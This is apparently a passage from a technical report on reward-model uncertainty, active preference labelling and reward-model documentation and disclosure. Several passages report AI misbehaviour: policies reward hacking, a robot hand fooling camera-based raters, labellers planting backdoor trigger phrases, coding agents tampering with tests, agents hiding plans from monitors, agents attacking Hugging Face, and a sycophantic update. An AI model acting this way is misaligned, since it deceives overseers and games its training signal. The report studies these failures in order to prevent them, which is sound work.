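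Pan, Yang and colleagues designed UARM for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to its advantage. The advantage is the response's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8 and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. The mean score of the four responses is 9, so the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one has an advantage of +1.66.

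UARM calculates a noise variance for each response from the width of its conformal interval. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, and treats the remainder, the signal variance, as real differences in quality. It uses the signal's standard deviation in place of the group's, and multiplies each advantage by a reliability weight:

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the response).

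The group variance in the illustration is about 44. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The average noise variance is about 26, which leaves a signal variance of about 18. The padded answer's weight is then 0.15, and its advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40. The useful answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more, because the unreliable score of 20 still counts fully towards the group's mean.

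UARM also seems to overestimate the noise when it converts from interval width. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 and squares the result. For a normal distribution, that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the calculated variance is four times the true one.

To test UARM, the researchers measured the squared error of each method's predicted ratings on the half of the test responses it was most certain about. UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback its error was 0.383, compared with 0.403 for the next best method and 1.481 for a model without uncertainty estimates, which was tested on randomly chosen halves. Because each method made its own predictions and selected its own responses, a lower error could come from better predictions, better selection, or both.

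Pan, Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM improves the trained policy and reduces reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. Their results, however, measure only prediction error on existing responses, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. UARM is therefore a promising way to estimate uncertainty, but its benefit in training has not yet been shown.

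### A conservative start that may have backfired

Training a policy cautiously before optimising it against a reward model may make later reward hacking worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for a policy first trained using DPO with a high KL coefficient, which keeps it close to the reference policy.

They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on GSM8K maths problems, using the mean score of three small reward models as the reward, and periodically measured its accuracy. At each measurement, they compared the reward score relative to its starting value with the accuracy relative to its starting value. They defined damage as the sum of the amounts by which the reward score was higher in this comparison.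 Damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

The paper's explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, that this narrower range is unfamiliar to the reward models, and that reinforcement learning exploits the resulting disagreement. The measurements support only part of this. Disagreement rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the entropy of the policy's output, which measures its variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three cases, and the high-β policy's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's. The proof in the appendix is meant to show that variety falls as β rises, but it shows entropy rising with β.

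The main result is also fragile:

- Three conditions fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. An exact test could therefore never give a p-value below about 0.17, although the paper reports one below 0.05.
- The weight on the KL penalty during reinforcement learning also increased with β, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.
- The damage measure divides by the starting accuracy. If a policy solved nothing in the first batch, the divisor would be about 0.0000001, and its first correct answers would count as an improvement of millions. One curve did reach about −3 million, which fits this explanation.

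In Sahoo and colleagues' paper, "conservative" refers to DPO's KL coefficient. They never lowered a score for being uncertain, so their experiment is not evidence against pessimistic scoring. The experiment does give developers a reason to test a policy during reinforcement learning, even if an earlier stage kept it close to the reference policy.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Large reasoning models often judge better than small reward models but take much longer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small reward model for most comparisons and sends only the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1.

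One system uses a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 6,766 preference pairs. The model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in their scores, so the arbitrary constant that can be added to individual scores doesn't matter. Its last layer, which is similar to a Bayesian linear head, estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how far each pair is from the training data. The system consults DeepSeek-R1 when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A small score difference alone doesn't trigger a call, because it can reflect disagreement among people that a better judge can't resolve.

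On RewardBench, they compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent | Time, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
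| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls understates the time needed to judge them. Selecting pairs by uncertainty was still more accurate than selecting them at random when both took about 540 seconds, at 90.6% compared with 89.1%. The gain was larger on RM-Bench, where the reward model alone was 68.0% accurate. Sending the judge the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised accuracy to 81.9%, while sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%.

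The benefit was smaller when the system was used to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the stronger judge, 29.8% when 18% of pairs were sent to it, and 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. Confirming differences this small would take repeated training runs.

Xu and colleagues treat any verdict from the judge other than a tie as an almost certain preference. If "almost certain" means 99%, each such verdict equals a score difference of 4.6, even when one response is only slightly better. Pairs sent to the judge could then outweigh those scored by the reward model.

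The stronger judge also has to be more accurate than the reward model on the cases it receives. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 95.5% of the time and the reward model 95.8%. No uncertainty threshold will catch the reward model's confident mistakes, but a developer can look for them by also sending the judge a small random sample of confident cases.

### Choosing which pairs to label

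If labels are expensive, a developer can use the uncertainty to choose pairs that will teach the reward model most. This is active learning, and researchers disagree about which pairs those are. Suppose the ensemble also scores a third response, C, at −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using one standard deviation either side of each mean, three selection rules give different answers:

| Rule | Reason for the choice | Pair it selects |
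|---|---|---|
| Closest mean scores | The outcome is hard to predict | A and B |
| Widest range of plausible preferences | The ensemble can't say who would win (33% to 91% for B over A) | A and B |
| Highest plausible preference | One response may be far better (up to 99.5% for B over C) | B and C |

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours labelling pairs of responses that are predicted to be nearly tied. These labels contribute more because, for a Bayesian linear head, a label's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response is preferred. This product is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 when p is 0.9. The paper reports more accurate reward models and better best-of-n results than earlier methods.

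In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt and used an ensemble of small heads to estimate the answers' scores and uncertainty. They then chose one pair of answers per prompt for an AI judge to label, and retrained the ensemble after every batch. They introduce two rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. One picks the pair with the highest plausible preference, as in the table's last row. The other draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

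Data chosen by these rules trained better policies and reward models than data chosen by the older rules, including the one that seeks the widest range. The results matched or beat those of fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. A likely reason is that a policy trained directly on pairs learns more from a clear contrast than from a near-tie whose label is nearly random. The method saves labels but adds computation, because it generates up to 30 responses per prompt and retrains the ensemble.

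Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. In each cycle, a policy wrote several responses, a judge labelled selected pairs, and the researchers trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The policies had up to 7 billion parameters. The active selection rule chose prompts where the policy's output was most varied, then pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. The resulting policies won no more comparisons than those trained on random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

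The rule did help when training was unstable. When a small Gemma model was trained for harmlessness with random selection, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, they fell by less than half a point.

These findings may be compatible. Thirty models of different sizes produce responses of very different quality, so the choice of pair matters. One policy's responses to a prompt are more alike, so a random pair may be nearly as useful as a chosen one. Oh and colleagues also tested a rule based on the policy's own probabilities, which provides little evidence about rules based on a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022) provide more direct evidence against those rules. They found that labelling the pairs on which their ensemble disagreed most was no better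 than labelling random pairs.

Neither of the 2026 experiments used human labellers. Active selection has the most to offer where an expert needs 10 to 15 minutes per pair, as in Lv and colleagues' project, because the extra computing is then small compared with the labelling effort. A developer can test whether it helps by labelling a few hundred pairs chosen by active selection and a few hundred chosen at random, then comparing the resulting reward models. Pairs chosen for their uncertainty are harder than typical ones and break the exchangeability that conformal intervals need, so the test and calibration sets should be chosen at random.

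### Declining to give a score

When no better judge is available, a developer can leave out uncertain cases. In reinforcement learning, this means removing each uncertain response from its group before calculating the group's mean score. Setting the response's score to zero is not equivalent, because the scores have no fixed zero point. In best-of-n sampling, the system can return an ordinary response from the reference policy if it cannot pick a winner with confidence.

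In the earlier invented example of 100 pairs, using only the 44 confident predictions cuts the error rate from 20% to 9% but leaves 56 pairs without a decision.

The omitted cases are also not a random sample. If labels are scarce in a certain language, most responses in that language will have uncertain scores, and the policy will learn little from them. A developer who counts omissions by language and topic can see where this happens and collect more labels there.

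### Calibration or ranking

Some of these uses need uncertainty estimates of the right size, while others only need larger estimates for less reliable scores. Doubling every estimate shows the difference, because it leaves their order unchanged:

| Use | Effect of doubling every standard deviation | What the use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | The penalty quadruples. At β = 4 the choice changes from B to A | Calibration |
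| Minimum of the ensemble | The lowest score drops further below the mean and may change the winner | Calibration |
| Variance-weighted KL penalty | The policy moves less overall | Calibration |
| UARM's reliability weights | Uncertain responses lose more influence, and whole groups may stop contributing | Calibration |
| Labelling the pair with the highest plausible preference | Uncertain responses gain an advantage over those with high mean scores | Calibration |
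| Sending the most uncertain 10% to a judge or labeller | None | Ranking |
| Leaving out the most uncertain 10% | None | Ranking |
| Leaving out cases to keep errors below a stated rate | The system leaves out too many cases | Calibration |

A fixed uncertainty threshold for sending pairs to a judge also depends on the size of the estimates. If the estimates doubled, many more pairs would go to the judge, but the developer would notice the higher bill and could raise the threshold. A badly sized variance penalty gives no such warning, because training still runs and the reward score still rises. Developers who have checked only how well the estimates rank cases can therefore start by sending a fixed share of cases, the most uncertain ones, to a judge. They can add a penalty once they have human ratings of the trained policy to set its weight.

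## What should the finished record contain, and what is disclosed today?

Suppose a developer sets a variance penalty using human ratings of one policy. If nobody records which policy it was, who rated it and which version of the reward model supplied the scores, the next team may copy the penalty into a project where it doesn't fit. A reward model record would prevent this, and several kinds of document already include some of what it should contain.

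### Datasheets, model cards and Reward Reports

A datasheet describes a dataset, including where it came from and how people collected and processed it. A model card describes a trained model, usually with its intended uses and test results. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a third document, the Reward Report, because a machine-learning task involves an objective as well as data and a model.

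A datasheet can record labelling instructions and individual votes, but not what the model learned from them. Model cards typically start with what someone needs to run the model. For example, NVIDIA's *Model Overview* of its 70-billion-parameter reward model gives the terms of use, the architecture, an input limit of 4,096 tokens and the output type, a number. To decide when to trust that number, users need other information, such as how labellers worked and which responses the developers tested.

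*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers revise for as long as the system runs. The paper explains that a new model card after every update would not be enough, because a card doesn't record why the designers chose to learn from feedback, what they expected to happen or what evidence would change their minds. Developers may also replace the model while the interface people use stays the same.

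The Reward Report proposed by Gilbert and colleagues has six parts. Its main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with users' ratings. Meta had already published a model card, a data card and a development logbook, all listed on ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3* page. Gilbert and colleagues combined such material with answers from the designers.

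| Part | What designers write down | Entry for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began on 15 June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, metrics to watch but not reward, known failures | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes; the share of unsafe messages as a metric to watch |
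| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest a decision | Users can downvote a message or post in the project's code repository |
| Implementation | How the reward works, how data flows into retraining, limitations | Safety classifiers; no answer on how to weigh users' votes against paid labels |
| Evaluation | Tests, and how far their results apply after release | Crowdworkers' ratings, from conversations of only 15 messages |
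| System maintenance | Review schedule, update triggers, changelog | No schedule; no trigger set by the designers; no updates by January 2023 |

The most useful entries concern the users' votes. Users gave a thumbs up to about 4% of the largest model's messages and marked 1.15% as off topic. Gilbert and colleagues point out that users may react only to exceptional messages, so the bot could be far less helpful than its ratings suggest. When crowdworkers judged a sample of the same messages, they agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. A developer planning to train a reward model on these votes would learn that they are sparse and that other people would have rated some of the messages differently.

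Other entries are missing or inconsistent. Two headings, on how the designers measure the reward and on engineering tricks, have no answer. The report also gives two accounts of what the system optimises. In one part, users' votes are a performance metric, and in another, the reward is based on minimising safety risk. BlenderBot 3 had no single explicit reward function, so the form's questions had no simple answer. According to the report, the goals could still change after launch.

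The maintenance part of the report came closest to being useful. It suggests a major public controversy as a possible update trigger, but the system instead changed through planned technical work. In June 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) introduced BlenderBot 3x, which Meta had trained on users' conversations and feedback. According to Clark (2023) in *Import AI 332*, Meta used this data to build reward models, and about 30% of the participants had held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The system now included a reward model whose training data came partly from people who were trying to break the system. A trigger such as "before we first train on user feedback" would have prompted an update before this change, whereas a public controversy comes after the harm.

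A second example in the same paper, a hypothetical system for smoothing motorway traffic, shows how a changelog works. One entry records that the designers found their simulated road too short and lengthened it from 500 to 800 metres after consulting the state transport agency. Later readers can see what changed, why, and which earlier results came from the shorter road.

Reward Reports are also suitable for systems that don't use reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends treating any deployed system that takes in data to pursue a designer's goal as if it were learning from rewards. A reward model that developers retrain monthly on new ratings fits that description, even if they only use it for best-of-n sampling.

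But Gilbert and colleagues designed the form for whole deployed systems, and it has no questions about the number of labels per pair, the uncertainty of a score or the amount of optimisation covered by the tests, all of which matter for a learned reward model. A developer could add these under "implementation" and "evaluation", and keep the triggers and changelog as they are.

### What outsiders can learn from disclosed details

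*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) proposes disclosure and auditing standards for companies that use RLHF. Its survey of what goes wrong with human feedback shows why outsiders would want these disclosures.

For example, OpenAI reported that roughly half of the labellers in one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of the labellers it hired were white. Casper and colleagues could compare these groups with the general population only because both companies had published the figures.

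The record should also describe what labellers could see. In an earlier experiment, people judged flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera, where people couldn't tell that it wasn't touching anything. A record that included the camera view would let a reader suspect this failure before anyone trained a robot.

The survey also warns that labellers increasingly use chatbots to do their work, and that a malicious labeller could teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. A record can address the first risk by stating the rules on AI assistance and how the developers enforce them. For the second, it can give the largest share of labels from any one person. If one labeller supplied 20% of the labels on a topic, an auditor would know to check those labels.

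### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including what the model is designed to optimise for. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice turns the duties into a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Three kinds of reader may see parts of it: the Commission's AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their own systems. These are the fields most relevant to a reward model:

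| Field | Suggested length | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | On request | No |
| How and why the provider made key design choices | 200 words | On request | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data, including how it annotated them | 300 words | On request | No |
| Cleaning and other processing of the data | 300 words | On request | Yes |
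| Measures to detect identifiable biases in the data | 200 words | On request | No |
| Intended or restricted uses | 200 words | On request | Yes |

Authorities must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and may ask only for what they strictly need. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The form does not provide for public access.

A provider can satisfy the training field without revealing much about a reward model. The form's sample answer covers preference training in one sentence, which describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to align it with human values. The sample doesn't mention a reward model, who the humans were or how the developers checked the result. Even a conscientious provider has only about 400 words to cover pretraining and every later stage.

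It is also unclear how far the form covers a reward model as a separate object. Three situations differ:

- **A reward model that stays inside the company.** The company never places it on the market, so it probably needs no form of its own. Authorities would learn about it from the general description of the policy's training.
- **A reward model from another developer.** The form has a field for model dependencies, but only for models that the provider modified or fine-tuned. A policy that learned from another company's scores is not a modified version of that company's reward model, so the dependency could go unlisted.
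- **A published reward model.** It usually starts from a general-purpose language model, but its output is a score. Whether it still counts as general-purpose is open to argument.

Providers have to describe the models they used to generate synthetic data, but the form also leaves unclear whether preference labels from a language model count as synthetic data. A provider could remove most of this doubt by attaching a reward model record to the form, and the authorities could ask for one when they request the training details.

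### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The facts listed in a record can support such an argument. For example, a developer might claim that training will not reward a coding agent for tampering with its tests, and cite as evidence the reward model's error rate on known cases of tampering. A reader would need the record to see where those cases came from.

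On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend cleaning up training datasets using AI agents and manual checks. Developers should also adjust graders, the programs or models that score an agent's work, to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see an agent's step-by-step reasoning, since an agent rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its plans from monitors.

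OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

These steps make internal records of graders more important, because someone has to show that a dataset review took place and what it changed. Outsiders still learn little from the steps about the reward models themselves. The measures that The Indian Express describes concern how developers should train and monitor models, and the guidelines don't extend to deployment. OpenAI also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation. Developers could usefully store each version of a reward model's record the same way.

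### A record for Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of them was the top scorer on RewardBench 2 in the earlier comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how they built the training data from 40 million existing preference pairs:

1. They collected public pairs from over 40 sources.
2. People checked some of the pairs, producing "gold" labels. Language models labelled others, producing "silver" labels, with similar gold examples in the prompt as a guide.
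3. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones and retrieved new pairs resembling those it found difficult. A pair it got wrong led to eight new ones. A pair it got right with 60% confidence led to four, and one it got right with 90% confidence led to one.
4. After eight rounds they had about 1 million pairs. Reward models and language models then filtered the rest without human help.

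The final training set has 26 million pairs. The table records what the paper's main text discloses about the 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, and notes where the paper refers readers to an appendix.

| Part of the record | Public in the main text | Missing from the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Base model, input limit of 16,000 tokens, size of the training set | A version history for the data |
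| Prompts and responses | Over 40 public sources; composition and licences in an appendix | Which models wrote the responses, and when |
| Labels | Rules for human checking, with the full protocol in an appendix; AI labelling method, with models and prompts in an appendix | Number of labellers, recruitment, pay, agreement, number of human-checked pairs |
| Merging and loss | Repeated AI verdicts, combined within each model and then across models; Bradley–Terry loss | How the team merged people's votes, and whether it kept them |
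| Uncertainty | A predicted preference for each pair, used to select data | Intervals, calibration, rate of confident mistakes |
| Validated range | Scores on seven benchmarks, from 77.3 to 96.4 | Confidence intervals, results by language, a check for overlap between the 26 million pairs and the benchmarks |
| Optimisation limit | Best-of-n curves that keep rising; RLHF results in an appendix | A largest tested KL divergence or a point at which to stop |
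| Permitted uses | A general aim of serving many tasks | Uses that the developers advise against |
| Review triggers | None | Events or dates that should prompt a new check |

A single record is worth keeping because a user who has to search a paper, several appendices and a web page can easily overlook a condition. A gap in disclosure doesn't show that the team skipped a check, though, and licence terms usually belong on a model's web page.

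This disclosure is detailed by the standards of the field, and it includes rare evidence that the labelling protocol matters. The same labellers checked three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each result. The starting model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. The new average was 71.4 when labellers saw only the conversation and the two responses, 72.1 when they had AI-written notes on what a good response needed, and 74.2 under the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Before the labels were checked, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is too large to be. A reader told only that people checked the labels could not tell which of the three datasets was used.

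The protocol also required the human labellers to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, and it let them consult other AI assistants as long as they made the final judgement themselves. This probably made the labels more accurate. But if the assistants make the same mistakes as the language models that produced the silver labels, the gold labels will contain some of those mistakes too, and tests against the gold labels won't reveal them. The record should therefore describe these labels as human judgements made with AI assistance, and name the assistants.

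Most of the training data had no such check. The first stage produced about 1 million pairs, roughly 4% of the final 26 million, and people checked only some of those. In the second stage, one filter kept a pair without further review if the best reward model so far gave the existing label a probability above 50%. If a public dataset wrongly labels a long answer with an error as the better one, and the reward model gives that label a probability of 55%, the filter keeps the pair and the next model is trained on the mistake. A second filter compares labels with a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, which could catch some of these cases. About 5 million pairs passed through that filter without new labelling. The main text doesn't fully break down how the 26 million pairs got their labels, and that breakdown would be the most valuable addition to the record.

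A user also needs to know that the team used the gold pairs to choose the best version of the reward model, find its weak spots, guide the AI labellers and train the model behind the second filter. After so much use, high accuracy on these pairs would be weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Results on the separate human-labelled set that the team kept for occasional checks would be better evidence.

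The version of the data matters because the experiments on data quality used an early collection of 16 million pairs, not the final one. In those experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs did. The finding probably carries over to the larger collection, but the record should make clear that this is an inference. An experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the 26 million pairs plus pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with the labels of the discarded pairs reversed. It scores 88.6 on average, compared with 85.8 for the standard version, so the name "Skywork-Reward-V2 8B" alone doesn't identify which version a developer used.

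The record should also list a model's ancestry under identity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A developer who assembled an ensemble from that leaderboard could easily end up with related models whose agreement is little evidence that they are right. Later models can also inherit problems from earlier ones. On the card for an earlier model, Skywork reports removing 4,957 pairs from its preference data because their text overlapped heavily with RewardBench prompts. The cleaned dataset became the starting data for the second generation, so anyone checking the newer models for overlap would want to know which version was used.

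Other developers can fill some of the gaps with their own tests. A team that wanted to use the model in a chat product might write this under permitted uses: "The model may be used for best-of-16 selection among English chat responses, after 400 comparisons by our own labellers. It may not be used for research reports, where an outside test found 109 of 160 pairs correct, or for reinforcement learning until people have compared policies at several KL divergences." The team could take its review triggers from the earlier list of events that call for a new check. The original developers could not have written these entries, because they depend on the product. A record for an open model therefore needs an owner at each company that uses the model.

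### Objections to disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. A collection of hard prompts with expert labels may have cost millions, and the weights on several reward signals could help a competitor copy a product's character. But many entries, such as an agreement rate, an error rate on known answers or a validated range, would greatly help someone decide whether to trust the model while giving little help to anyone trying to copy it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues published their filtering rules and even their batch size, so disclosure is possible, though a company that releases its models openly has less to protect than one that sells access.

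Cost is a stronger objection to some entries than to others. Recording the pay rate or the merging rule takes minutes if someone does it at the time, but new measurements are expensive. If labellers need 10 to 15 minutes per comparison, as for long research reports, 400 comparisons take 67 to 100 hours, and testing a policy at five points during training takes 333 to 500 hours. A university group with a prototype can't be expected to pay for that, but without measuring anything it can still warn the next user by writing "uncertainty not measured" and "no optimisation limit tested". A company whose reward model shapes a product with millions of users has a much weaker case for leaving those entries blank.

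Publishing a reward model's weaknesses could also help people exploit them. If an automated judge ranks job applications or essays, applicants who learn that it favours numbered lists will write numbered lists. Labellers who know which hidden test items a developer uses can be careful on those and careless elsewhere. However, secrecy does little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, because optimisation finds errors by trial, as the experiments on overoptimisation showed. Anyone can also probe an open model directly. The sensible compromise is to publish the kind and size of each known bias, but withhold the test items and the examples that trigger the bias most strongly.

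The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will read the record. The BlenderBot 3 report had blank entries and no trigger from the designers, and OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT‑4o update although testers had already voiced unease. More pages would not have changed either outcome. A record affects decisions only if something depends on it. Training software could block a run when the planned KL divergence exceeds the recorded limit, or when the policy's base model isn't on the list of those tested. A named person could override the block but would have to give a reason in the changelog. This works for entries that are numbers or names, but judging whether labellers' instructions reward the right things still takes a reader with time and authority.

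### Private disclosure to auditors

Developers can meet several of these objections by showing the full record to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publishing a shorter version:

| Entry | Public version | Auditor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Recruitment, instructions, labels per pair, agreement | Individual votes and a random sample of pairs |
| Known biases | Kind and measured size | Examples that trigger them |
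| Reward signals | What each one measures | Their weights and how these changed |
| Hidden quality checks | Method and pass rate | The test items |
| Validated range | Complete | Access to score new responses |

Individual votes can identify people even without names, which is another reason to limit who sees them. If participants have agreed, developers can publish more. Meta told BlenderBot 3 users that their conversations would become public, and later released them after removing identifying details.

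An auditor who reads only the developer's documentation can't detect a mistake that the developer doesn't know about. The last row of the table is therefore the most important. With access to the reward model, the auditor can measure its errors directly on new pairs labeled by experts. The EU form describes the model but doesn't provide a way to test it.

Confidential audits leave the public relying on the auditor, whom the developer may be paying. Publishing the auditor's name, the questions they examined and any access the developer refused would help readers judge how far to trust the audit. The developer can also publish a hash of each private version of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. After an incident, investigators could use the hash to confirm that the record they receive is the one that existed before launch.
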